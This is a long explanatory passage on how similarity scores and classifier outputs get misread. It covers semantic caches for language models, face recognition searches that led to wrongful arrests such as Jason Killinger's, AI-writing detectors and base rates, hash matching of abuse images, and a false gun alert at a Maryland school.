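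In the one deployed system that Frias audited, the guard was supposed to raise an alarm when a rewrite's similarity score fell below 0.60. It never did so in these tests, approving all 15 faithful rewrites but also all 56 that altered the meaning, the lowest of which scored 0.832. The score was especially bad at ranking changes of "must" to "should" and changes to quantities, which could matter a great deal in a clinical instruction.

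These results come from a small study by one author. Each of the four kinds of pair had only ten examples per task, one annotator labelled them, and one language model generated the texts. Frias ran the library components on these texts, not inside working products. The encoders' almost perfect scores on wording fell to between 62% and 93% when the two levels of overlap were closer together.

None of the four test suites in the audited components included two texts with similar wording and opposite decisions. Frias did not ask the developers what they believed, so it is unclear whether they had not thought of this case or knew about it and left it untested. At least one practitioner saw the danger. Schroeder, Desai and colleagues' slides for the semantic cache vCache (*Verified Semantic Prompt Caching*) quote a researcher at an international car-sharing company who decided against using a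 semantic cache because its rate of false matches was "too high and unpredictable". This is a single anonymous comment in a presentation of a rival product, but it shows that someone can measure the problem and refuse to deploy.

### The same cutoff with two encoders

A cutoff that an integrator has tested carefully may stop protecting against errors when the encoder changes. Encoders tend to crowd their embeddings into a narrow part of the available space, some more than others, which raises similarity scores. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with ratings rescaled to 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another.

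Out of 1,000 pairs, about 245 would have a human rating of at least 0.8. Suppose a system should accept only those. With the encoder all-mpnet, a cosine cutoff of 0.8 accepts 175 pairs, about 128 correctly and 47 wrongly, and misses 117 that it should accept. With gte-base, the same cutoff accepts 845 pairs, including almost all of the 245 but also about 600 that people rated below 0.8. The two encoders rank the pairs about equally well and differ mainly in the scores they assign.

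A lower cutoff can fail completely. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu, 2026) simulated caches with a cutoff of 0.55. With the MiniLM encoder, two random queries have an average cosine of about 0, and the median score between a query and its nearest neighbour is roughly 0.55. With gte-base, random queries average between 0.69 and 0.76, depending on the dataset, so two unrelated questions will usually pass. With gte-base and the same cutoff, the cache answered every query from its store instead of calling the language model. An operator would have seen a hit rate (the share of queries answered from the cache) of 100%, which looks like a great success.

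They fixed the experiment by moving the cutoff to 0.85, which held the same position among gte-base's scores as 0.55 did among MiniLM's. The cache began to miss again, but they caution that this does not make its matches valid.

### Why a better cutoff may not exist

No cutoff can fully separate valid pairs from invalid ones if their similarity scores overlap. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, call a cache match valid if the stored answer fully satisfies the new question, including any conditions and instructions in it. A match can be invalid even when the two questions are identical. If the cache holds the wrong answer "the Matterhorn" for "What is the tallest mountain in the Alps?", someone who asks the same question again will get that answer despite a perfect similarity score.

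Write $s(p)$ for the score of a pair $p$, and suppose the system accepts the pair when $s(p)\ge t$. Let $v$ be a valid pair and $w$ an invalid pair that scores at least as high, so that $s(w)\ge s(v)$. If the cutoff admits $v$, then $s(v)\ge t$, and therefore

$$s(w)\ge s(v)\ge t .$$

So the cutoff admits $w$ as well. Any cutoff high enough to block the bad pair also blocks the good one.

In the shop example, the crude word-counting embedding scores "I no longer want what I bought" at 0 against the stored cancellation request and "Please do not cancel my order" at 0.82. A cutoff that lets the first customer cancel also cancels the second customer's order. Learned embeddings reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. In Schroeder and colleagues' slides, "Explain Round Robin scheduling" and "Explain Shortest Job First scheduling" score above 0.92, although they ask about different ways of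 sharing out a computer's time. The slides give only "above 0.75" for a pair asking where Roger Federer was born and in which town he grew up, and they present that pair as a match, although a person can grow up in a different town from the one they were born in.

The argument applies to one encoder at a time, and it doesn't show how often such pairs occur. An operator can also avoid most errors by setting a very high cutoff and giving up most of the savings. How much of the savings is lost depends on the traffic. Zhang and colleagues replayed three public collections of prompts through a cache with a cutoff of 0.90, using the e5 encoder. Only 15.8% of the matches were valid for chat prompts and 14.2% for web searches, compared with 53.3% for classification prompts. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) tested fixed cutoffs of 0.97,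 0.98 and 0.99 on five streams of queries, with limits on wrong answers of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. Even the strictest cutoff stayed within the limit in only 10 of the 15 combinations of stream and limit, and in the worst case its error rate was about five times the limit.

Two texts can get a high similarity score because they share a template, even when they need different answers. Kulkarni and colleagues had a language model judge whether the answer to a stored question would also answer a new one. Among the closest tenth of matches in a collection of chats, where the median cosine similarity was about 0.95, the judge accepted only 8.9%. Many of the prompts shared a long template, such as an instruction to complete a text, and differed only in the text to complete. The judge was a small model that nobody checked against human ratings, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the explanation applies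 to any business that sends thousands of prompts built from the same template.

A better method of comparing the same embeddings may help, but it can't recover information the encoder has discarded. The word-counting embedding ignores order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same numbers, and no calculation on those numbers can tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues use information theory to make the general point that an embedding contains no more information about whether a match is valid than the original text does, and may contain less.

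### Calibrating the score

Tacheny's reply to the differences between encoders is to translate each one's scores onto a common scale. One version fits an S-shaped curve,

$$g(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}},$$

where $s$ is the cosine and the numbers $a$ and $b$ are chosen separately for each encoder, to bring $g(s)$ as close as possible to human ratings of 5,749 pairs. The embeddings stay as they are, so nobody has to rebuild a search index. On new pairs, a calibrated cutoff of 0.8 made 82.8% of gte-base's accepted pairs correct, up from 29.0%, and 80.3% of all-mpnet's, up from 73.4%. An integrator can then change encoders without the cutoff silently changing its meaning.

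Calibration keeps the pairs in the same order because $g$ always rises with $s$. An invalid pair that scored above a valid one still does, so the argument about overlap still applies. About one accepted pair in five was still wrong by the standard of the human ratings. The scale also depends on what the raters were asked to judge. When Tacheny applied the curves to a dataset whose raters had judged how related sentences were, the average gap between all-mpnet's scores and the human ratings grew from 0.041 before calibration to 0.111 after. A calibrated score of 0.8 predicts a similarity rating of 0.8, which, as Tacheny points out, is not the probability that a cached answer is correct.

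### Learning a cutoff for each stored answer

Schroeder and colleagues' vCache learns separately for each stored question how the chance of a correct match rises with similarity, instead of applying one cutoff to every question. The operator sets a maximum error rate, $\delta$. Sometimes the cache calls the language model even though it has a close match, checks whether the new answer agrees with the stored one, and uses the result as a label for that entry.

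Suppose that, on a cautious reading of those labels, the stored answer has a probability $\alpha$ of being right for the new question. The cache then reuses it with a probability of at most $\delta/(1-\alpha)$, so the chance of giving a wrong answer is at most

$$(1-\alpha)\times\frac{\delta}{1-\alpha}=\delta .$$

With a limit of 1% and an $\alpha$ of 0.9, the cache reuses the answer one time in ten and otherwise calls the model. Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.99, it can reuse the answer every time. The cache can thus learn to require a very close match for an entry about Round Robin scheduling and a looser one for an entry with few near neighbours.

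This loses many potential savings. In Cui and colleagues' tests, vCache kept within its limit in 14 of 15 combinations, but it never reused an answer until the entry had four labels. On three of the streams, 33% to 64% of its decisions involved entries with fewer than four. Their own cache, Surplus, pools labels across paraphrases of the same question and keeps checking a random share of the answers it would otherwise reuse. It stayed within the limit in all 15 combinations and served 40% more queries from the cache than vCache did on those three streams.

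Neither design stops an invalid question from outscoring a valid one for the same entry. Both keep the resulting errors below an agreed rate, but that rate counts a wrong opening time the same as a wrong dose. "Correct" in these caches means that the stored answer agrees with what the language model would produce now, so an integrator who reads a 1% error limit as a promise of 99% accuracy is again misreading what a number measures. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a cache built on vCache's principles, but not its original code, on tasks where the model itself was usually wrong. Between 62% and 92% of the reused answers were wrong too.

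### Checking the texts themselves

Another approach uses similarity only to find a candidate match, then has a second component read both texts. The second component can catch a "not" that barely changed the embeddings. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, a language model took 4.4 seconds to judge each match, long enough to remove much of the benefit of a cache.

*Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) runs the check in the background so that users don't wait for it. A language model judges a possible match, and the cache reuses the answer for later requests only if the model approves. The model's mistakes therefore affect only those later requests. If it wrongly approves 2% of the pairs it judges, and 10% of traffic receives answers it approved, the check adds wrong answers to at most 0.2% of all requests. This estimate depends on the 2% error rate, which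 the operator has to measure on its own traffic.

A second component is not necessarily better. Frias tried a natural language inference model, a classifier trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. It ranked faithful rewrites above altered ones 83% of the time on one set of texts, but only 53% of the time on a set written separately. The balanced accuracy of a simpler fix, which combined the cosine with a count of shared words, fell from 75% to 53% after a similar change of texts. A team that tested either method only on examples it had written itself could have deployed one that performed close to chance on other texts. Current language models are probably much better at detecting a plain reversal, but the same kind of test would show whether they also catch a changed quantity or a "must" softened to "should".

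A system can also limit the damage by relying less on the score. In *KGCache*, Stanic, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a cache for questions that a language model answers from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. When a new question resembles an old one, the cache reuses the facts retrieved for the old question, but the model still reads the new question and writes a fresh answer. Wrong facts can still mislead the model, so the team set the similarity cutoff separately for each of two datasets, at 0.90 and 0.95, after checking how well the reused facts matched those a normal search would have found. At those settings, their measure of answer quality stayed within 1.2 percentage points of its value without the cache.

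## Why are face search results treated as identifications?

A face search works much like the text matchers in semantic caches, but it compares embeddings of faces instead of text. Someone then has to decide whether a high score means that two pictures show the same person. In the United States, police have arrested people after getting that decision wrong. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has sued police over such arrests, knows of 15 people arrested this way, according to ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police run, and the count leaves out anyone who never learned that a search had led to their arrest.

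### From a probe image to a list of candidates

An investigator starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person, often from a surveillance camera. The software compares the probe's embedding with that of every picture in a database, which may hold mugshots, driving licence photos or pictures from social media. It then returns the closest pictures, sorted by score, as a candidate list. Depending on the settings, the list includes everyone above a threshold or a fixed number of people, such as the top 20. A fixed-length list is always full, however poor the matches are. A person then decides which candidate, if any, appears in the probe image.

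Verification differs from search in that the software compares one face with one claimed identity. For example, a passport gate compares a traveller's face with the photo in the passport and opens if the similarity score is high enough. The passport itself also supports the traveller's claim about who they are. In a search, nobody has claimed an identity, and the right person may not be in the database at all.

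Each vendor scores matches on its own scale, so the same number can mean a strong match from one algorithm and a weak one from another. Some vendors report percentages, and Amazon publishes advice on which threshold to use with its own, but these percentages are not probabilities. Even a score calibrated on pairs of pictures would not give the chance that a candidate is the right person, because that also depends on how many faces the software searched and whether the right person's face was among them.

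### How many false candidates to expect

Suppose an algorithm's false match rate is 1 in 100,000, meaning that when it compares pictures of two different people, it scores them above the threshold once in every 100,000 comparisons. If police search a database of $N$ = 500,000 faces with this false match rate, $f$, and the person they want is not in it, the average number of false candidates is

$$N\times f=500{,}000\times\frac{1}{100{,}000}=5 .$$

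The chance of getting at least one is

$$1-(1-f)^N\approx 1-e^{-5}\approx 0.993 .$$

So the search will almost always produce a suspect, even though every suspect it can produce is innocent.

Suppose that police run 1,000 searches, that the person they want is in the database half the time, and that the algorithm always ranks that person first when they are there. The top candidate is right in 500 searches. About 497 of the other 500 also return a top candidate, who is always the wrong person. An officer who always trusted the top candidate would therefore be wrong about half the time, even though the algorithm never missed anyone in the database. A stricter threshold with a false match rate of 1 in 10 million would cut the 497 wrong results to about 24, but it would also miss more of the people police want, especially in blurry pictures.

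A shop or casino that checks every visitor against a list of barred people makes even more comparisons. The table applies the rate of 1 in 100,000 to three invented cases.

| Task | Comparisons | Average number of false matches |
|---|---|---|
| Check one traveller against one passport photo | 1 | 0.00001 |
| Search 500,000 stored faces for one suspect | 500,000 | 5 |
| Check 10,000 visitors a day against 2,000 barred people | 20 million a day | 200 a day |

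At the stricter rate, the casino would still get two false alerts a day. If one barred person also triggered an alert that day, two of the three alerts would be wrong. This is the same base rate problem as with the shop's fraud classifier, but the target is much rarer.

These calculations assume that any two strangers are equally likely to match. But Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) note in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* that algorithms are more likely to confuse people of the same gender, age and race. False candidates therefore tend to look like the person in the probe image, which makes them hard for a human reviewer to reject.

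### The arrest of Jason Killinger

On the night of 16 September 2023, Jason Killinger, a UPS truck driver, was playing craps at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada. That March, the casino had barred another man, whom the court papers call M.E., for sleeping on the premises. *Complaint*, by Killinger's lawyer (Keyser-Cooper, 2025), gives Killinger's account and quotes the police officer's body camera recording with timestamps. As Killinger was leaving at about 3 a.m., a guard called him "Mike" and asked for identification. The guard read his driving licence, apologised and backed off. Moments later, other guards handcuffed him and took him to the security office.

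When Officer Richard Jager of the Reno police arrived, the guards told him that their face recognition software had matched Killinger to M.E. at 100%. The complaint does not show the software's screen, so the figure could have been a score, a rounded score or the guards' way of describing an alert. Jager looked at both men's licences and decided that one man had used two identities. A records check showed that both licences were valid. Jager then told his supervisor that he had a feeling Killinger had "a hookup" at the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues licences. The supervisor thought they would have to arrest Killinger and check his fingerprints.

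Killinger asked Jager to compare the endorsements on the licences. Killinger's allowed him to pull double and triple trailers, and M.E.'s did not. According to the complaint, Jager confirmed this and arrested him anyway. The complaint also lists differences in height, eye colour, signature, weight (50 pounds) and age (at least five years). Killinger offered to show a pay stub he had left in his vehicle, but Jager told him that only fingerprints would settle his identity. Jager said he would normally have cited him for trespassing, but could not cite a man he couldn't identify, so he booked him into jail as "John Doe".

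The fingerprints showed that he was Killinger. According to the complaint, he had spent about 11 hours in custody and nearly four in handcuffs. The city still prosecuted him for trespassing, now under his own name. On 9 November 2023, a judge dismissed the case, but the city had a year to refile it.

### The suits against the officer and the city

Killinger sued the casino, which settled for an undisclosed sum, and in July 2025 he sued Jager. The complaint accuses Jager of malicious prosecution, excessive force, and fabricating evidence by writing that Killinger had presented "conflicting identification" when every document he had was in his own name. These are allegations, though the recording leaves little doubt about what Jager said that night.

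In late March 2026, federal judge Miranda Du ruled that Killinger could add the city as a defendant. She also held that Jager has qualified immunity for the arrest, while other claims against him, including fabrication and excessive force, continued (Our Town Reno, *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*). Qualified immunity shields officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law, so the ruling does not by itself mean the arrest was lawful. By September, the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, had taken up Killinger's cause (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance*). The suit was still going in October, when *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) described the city's liability as depending on how it had trained its officers.

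### What the vendor, the casino and the police believed

The complaint doesn't name the company that made the software or describe what it told the casino. The company may have warned that a match is only a lead, or it may have advertised near-perfect accuracy. Without its manual or contract, nobody can tell whether the mistake began with the company.

By Killinger's account, the first guard at the casino took a valid licence as proof that the software was wrong, but the other staff dismissed the licence because the software had found a match. They may have known something the first guard did not, such as the reported 100%, or they may have been following an instruction to detain anyone the system flagged.

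Jager's beliefs are easier to trace because he kept explaining them on camera. His remarks show that he knew the software could be wrong, although the complaint that quotes them argues that this never dawned on him. He told Killinger that he might have a double, and that if the fingerprints cleared him he could tell the casino "your software has made a critical error". At the jail, Jager said he partly believed Killinger. But he also said that "usually those systems are pretty good" and that police had used them to catch homicide suspects. People learn folk theories from stories like these. Officers hear about the searches that caught a killer, but rarely about the false candidates that a detective discarded.

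He also treated the software's match and his own impression of the photos as two separate pieces of evidence. He told Killinger that the computer "makes the same determinations that my feeble human brain does". But the software flagged Killinger because he looked like M.E., so anyone comparing the photos would probably see the likeness too, even if the photos showed different men. The differences in height, weight and trailer endorsements were better evidence, because the software had not used them to make the match.

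Jager later testified under oath that he had received no training in face recognition (This Is Reno, 2026). Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that he also testified that the department's custom and policy was to accept matches from reputable businesses as a means of identification. After attending a training session, he admitted that he would not make the same decision again. An officer facing a lawsuit has a reason to blame custom, so his testimony is weaker evidence about the department than the recording is about him. If the testimony is accurate, the department shared Jager's belief, and another officer on duty that night might have done the same.

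People further removed from the search may also act on its result. In July 2025, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps on a warrant that police in Fargo, North Dakota, had obtained. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists her among the people wrongly arrested because police relied on face recognition. Jager had heard that software was involved and could compare the man in front of him with M.E.'s licence. A marshal with a warrant has a name and a judge's signature but may never see the score or the other candidates, so the marshals could have arrested Lipps even if they understood face searches perfectly.

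### How displayed results sway people

Showing people a score or a verdict can change how alike two faces look to them. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) tested this with 149 US adults recruited online. Participants compared a surveillance picture of a man who had supposedly committed an armed robbery with three candidates from a simulated face search. Each candidate had a randomly assigned "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84.

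Participants rated the similarity of the candidate labeled 98 at an average of 4.21 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.58 for the one labeled 90 and 3.20 for the one labeled 84. About 74% then picked one of the three as the robber, although they could have answered "none of them". The researchers had found the candidates through reverse image searches for people who looked like the suspect, so presumably all three were innocent.

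In a second task, the candidates had random biographical details instead of scores, and participants most often picked the one who had supposedly committed similar crimes. The study's abstract reports an effect on who was picked only for the biographies, so the main finding about scores is that they changed how similar the faces seemed. Only 21 participants made fewer than two errors on an attention check of six statements about what they had seen, and the researchers kept everyone in the analysis. People who were barely paying attention may have relied on the scores more than an investigator would, or may have ignored them and made the effect look smaller than it is.

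Howard and colleagues tested verdicts instead of scores. In 2019, they gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet of face pairs and asked how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told that either a computer or a human had chosen it. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the opposite label. The researchers excluded 33 volunteers who misjudged pairs of celebrity faces.

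The labels shifted the volunteers' answers by a full step on a seven-point scale, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the pair showed the same person. The volunteers could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones equally well with or without labels, but the labels changed how much resemblance they needed to see before they called two faces a match. They said they trusted computers more than humans to identify people, yet the labels influenced them equally whether they were told the source was a computer or a person. Correcting people's beliefs about computers may therefore not solve the problem, since the effect did not seem to depend on those beliefs.

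Neither experiment tested police officers, casino guards or trained face examiners. The closest evidence from practitioners concerns fingerprints. In a 2012 experiment by Dror and colleagues, which the 2025 study cites, fingerprint examiners received computer search results in a random order. They spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was. The order of the list influenced them despite their experience, so a score may also influence experienced face examiners, though this is an inference from fingerprints to faces.

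### Using a search as a lead

Defenders of face searches can accept all of this and still argue that a search is useful if someone checks the result independently. Official US guidance is consistent with this argument. Biometric Update's *Nevada facial recognition project draws scrutiny over privacy, police oversight* describes a policy template from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the Justice Department. Under the template, search results are advisory, are not positive identifications, and do not establish probable cause (the legal standard for an arrest) without further investigation.

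The arithmetic supports this argument. In the hypothetical search of 500,000 faces, detectives get about five innocent candidates, plus the right person if they are in the database and the software finds them. Suppose the detectives then check each candidate's phone records, which wrongly place an innocent person at the scene one time in 100. Over 100 such searches, about five of the 500 innocent candidates would remain after the check. The detectives would have narrowed half a million faces to a few people worth questioning, which they could hardly have done by hand.

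The check has to use information other than the face. Looking at the same photographs again is a poor test, partly because people are not very good at comparing faces. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites research in which even professional face examiners made errors about 30% of the time on average in simulated searches. Real probe images are usually worse than the ones in those tests. Training might help, although the paper calls the evidence unclear.

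A witness who picks the suspect from photographs is also judging a face, so the choice is not separate evidence. If the software has found an innocent person who closely resembles the offender, that person is likely to stand out in the line-up. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023 after a false match and a witness's choice from a photo line-up. The ACLU's *Woodruff v. Oliver* summarises its brief supporting her lawsuit, which argued that the department's reliance on flawed technology had tainted the investigation. In Killinger's case, fingerprints were a good independent check, and Jager was right that they would settle the matter. But he arrested Killinger to check them, when the casino's player's card records could have tested the match without taking him to jail.

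Police may also fail to follow a rule that matches are only leads. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge allowed a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio to proceed in November 2026. According to the suit, police in Florence, Kentucky, had such a policy. In an Ohio case, the ACLU and other groups say that a detective was warned that a search result was only an investigative lead, but called it an "identification" when he applied for a search warrant. They also accuse him, in a brief summarised in NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), of removing any mention of the technology from his sworn statement. If that is true, a mistaken belief may not explain what he did, because a detective who thought the search had reliably identified the suspect would have had little reason to hide it from the judge.

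## What happens when a classifier's output is read as a match or a fact?

A face search returns pictures that an investigator can compare with the probe image, but many classifiers return only a label and a score, such as "AI-generated, 93%". A reader may take this for a match and assume that the software found the same thing somewhere else, or take it for a fact and assume that there is nothing left to check. Teachers can easily make both mistakes, because they use one kind of software to look for copied essays and another to look for AI-written ones.

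Plagiarism software compares an essay with stored web pages, publications and earlier student work, and reports how much of the text matches. A match doesn't prove cheating, since the student may have quoted the source properly, but the teacher can open the source and compare the two passages. An AI-writing detector is a classifier trained on human and machine writing, and it infers from an essay's wording whether a person or a machine wrote it. The teacher has no source to check, because a language model normally composes new text for each request. A teacher may still see both results as percentages in one report.

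The detector's percentage is also ambiguous. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used Pangram, a commercial detector that scores each segment of a text before giving an overall confidence score and label. A figure of 30% could therefore mean that 30% of the text looks machine-written, or that there is a 30% chance that a machine wrote all of it. Researchers can also fail to separate the two meanings. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) calls three vendors' outputs AI probabilities, but applies its cutoff to a quantity named "fraction_ai". Of the other detectors it tested, one flags texts that score 0.5 or higher, and another flags texts that score below 0.85.

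### Why a confident label can be wrong

Like the online shop's four-label classifier, a detector with only the labels "human" and "AI" has no correct label for some inputs, such as an essay that a student wrote and a chatbot then polished. It also has to label kinds of writing missing from its training data, and it may give those labels high scores. A "mixed" label helps with the polished essay, but the teacher still has to decide what to do about it.

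A score that is calibrated in one place can be badly wrong in another. Suppose a developer tests a detector on a collection in which half the essays are AI-written, and finds that nine out of ten essays with a score of 0.9 are AI-written. The odds are 9 to 1. At a college where only 2% of essays are AI-written, the odds for an essay with the same score become

$$9\times\frac{0.02}{0.98}\approx0.18,$$

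which is a probability of about 16%. This assumes that human and AI essays at the college resemble those in the test. The detector and the score have not changed, but AI essays are much rarer.

Yes-or-no flags depend on the base rate too, as with the shop's fraud classifier. Suppose a college checks 10,000 essays, of which 2%, or 200, are AI-written. The detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,800. That makes 180 right flags and 98 wrong ones, so about 65% of the flags are right. In general, if $b$ is the base rate, $r$ is the share of AI essays caught and $f$ is the share of human essays wrongly flagged (the false positive rate), then

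$$\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{br}{br+(1-b)f}.$$

In this example, more than a third of the flagged students wrote their own essays. A teacher who hears that the detector wrongly flags only 1% of human essays may instead conclude that a flagged student is 99% likely to have cheated. The detector's accuracy, the share of all 10,000 essays it labels correctly, is 98.8%, but a detector that flagged nothing would score 98%.

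| Essays written by AI | Human essays wrongly flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 2% | 1% | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 20% | 1% | 1,800 | 80 | 96% |
| 2% | 0.02% | 180 | 2 | 99% |

### Recent error rates for AI-writing detectors

The last row uses a false positive rate that a real detector has achieved. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts, or 0.02%. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be as high as 0.11%, but even at that rate the detector would wrongly flag only about 11 of the college's 9,800 human essays. Smaller tests can't establish rates this low. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, made no errors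 on 200 human texts, but a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would also make no errors on a sample of that size about 13% of the time.

Pangram had a low rate of false flags but missed many AI-rewritten abstracts. It labelled 26.5% of those in the social sciences and 45.2% of those in the health sciences as fully human-written, and the rate depended strongly on which language model rewrote them. A teacher who treats a "human" label as a fact will therefore clear many students who used AI.

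Lightly edited text is harder to judge. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on abstracts published between 2013 and 2015, before ChatGPT existed. Neither flagged any of the originals, but after a language model had lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Those flags are correct if the college bans all help from AI, but if it allows help with grammar, a teacher who relies on them would accuse students who did nothing wrong. The detectors also flagged 14.9% and 8.9% of original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, but some of those authors may have used AI. When the researchers disguised AI rewrites with further "humanization", the detectors caught fewer than 4% of them. A student who sets out to cheat may therefore be less likely to be flagged than one who only asks a chatbot to tidy up the wording.

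A detector's error rate also depends on how people interpret its output. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release, and found very low false positive rates for the label "AI". An admissions office that also counted GPTZero's "mixed" label and its less confident verdicts as AI use would raise the rate about tenfold, and might not know the effect was that large.

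A second detector helps somewhat, but it is not a fully independent check. In the newspaper study, researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. The detectors disagreed on 118 articles, and in 108 of these GPTZero found no AI where Pangram had labelled the article AI. The study doesn't establish which detector was right in each case. If two detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human essays at random, both would flag only one in 10,000, but the real rate is probably higher because some human writing is likely to trigger both.

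### The case against Workado

Some users get their mistaken beliefs from the seller. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a proposed settlement with Workado, which sold an AI-writing detector to consumers. According to an FTC notice (2025), Workado had claimed more than 98% accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. Independent testing on general-purpose writing found 53% accuracy, the National Law Review reports, and an FTC official compared the product to a coin toss.

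The complaint offers an explanation for the gap. Workado said it had developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the model's developers had trained it to classify only academic writing effectively. A customer who pasted in a blog post would still have received a label. The final order bars Workado from making claims about a detector's effectiveness without reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. Because Workado settled, no court tested the allegations. If they are true, even a customer who understood base rates and calibration could have trusted the detector too much.

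### Matching known illegal images and classifying new ones

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) describes two methods that online services use to look for images of child sexual abuse: matching and classification. To match known images, software computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of images that people have already judged illegal. Some hashes find only exact copies, while others, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also find cropped or resized copies. Neither kind can find new images, so companies use classifiers for those. A reviewer checking an image flagged by a classifier has no earlier file to compare it with.

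The companies' reported error rates are not directly comparable, because each company counts errors in its own way.

| Company | What the figure covers | Error rate in 2023 and 2024 | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Matches with known material | 1.14% and 0.54% | A reviewer did not confirm the flag |
| Yubo | New images and grooming (soliciting children for sex) | 20% and 13% | Moderators took no action on the flag |
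| Meta | All its methods together | 0.32% and 0.12% | Meta reversed its action |

Google's and Yubo's figures fit the expectation that matching makes fewer errors than classification, although Yubo's also include text conversations. Meta's figure leaves out mistakes that users didn't appeal or that Meta upheld on appeal. In 2023, users appealed about 254,500 of Meta's decisions and won about 11,600 times.

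The Commission also cites an estimate that PhotoDNA's false positive rate is at most 1 in 50 billion. This is compatible with Google's 1.14%, which is the share of flags that reviewers rejected (18 out of 1,576), whereas the PhotoDNA figure appears to describe how often harmless images match. Microsoft checked 11.7 billion items in 2023, so if the estimate applies to each item, the expected number of false matches that year is below one. If it applies to each comparison between two hashes, a harmless image checked against a million entries has at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of a false match. A correct match can still lead to a false accusation if someone added a legal image to the list by mistake. Several companies told the Commission that they check their lists for such errors.

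The report itself confuses precision with the false positive rate. According to the report, Thorn, a nonprofit that makes detection tools, says its classifier can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Precision is the share of flags that are right, so it depends on how common illegal images are. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of illegal images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. If one image in ten is illegal, about 99% of its flags are right. If one in 10,000 is illegal, a million images produce 90 right flags and about 1,000 wrong ones, so only about 8% are right. Lawmakers who read the two figures as equivalent could greatly underestimate how many innocent people a scanning law would affect.

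In 2022, The New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures before a video consultation. Google's software flagged the images, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google did not restore the account. The photographs were new, so they could not have been on any list of known images. The software may have correctly detected a naked child, but its label could not show why the father took the pictures.

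### A false gun alert at a Maryland school

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. Omnilert software, which was scanning the school's cameras for guns, flagged something in his hand. The state's inspector general for education later concluded that the position and angle of his hand had triggered the alert, rather than the Doritos bag alone. According to the lawsuit that the four students filed in November 2026, the software gave a 90% probability of a gun. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes how Omnilert's staff reviewed the alert and passed it on.

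In the timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police representative had looked at the images and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Simpson's *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four before one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert."

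The police received a guess about an object as a report of an armed person, much as a face search led to a warrant for Angela Lipps. But the principal's mistake may have had little to do with misunderstanding classifiers. Local news outlet The Banner reports that the principal opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the video. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the alert's cancellation. Even a principal who knew that most alerts were false might have called the police about one that still seemed to be open.

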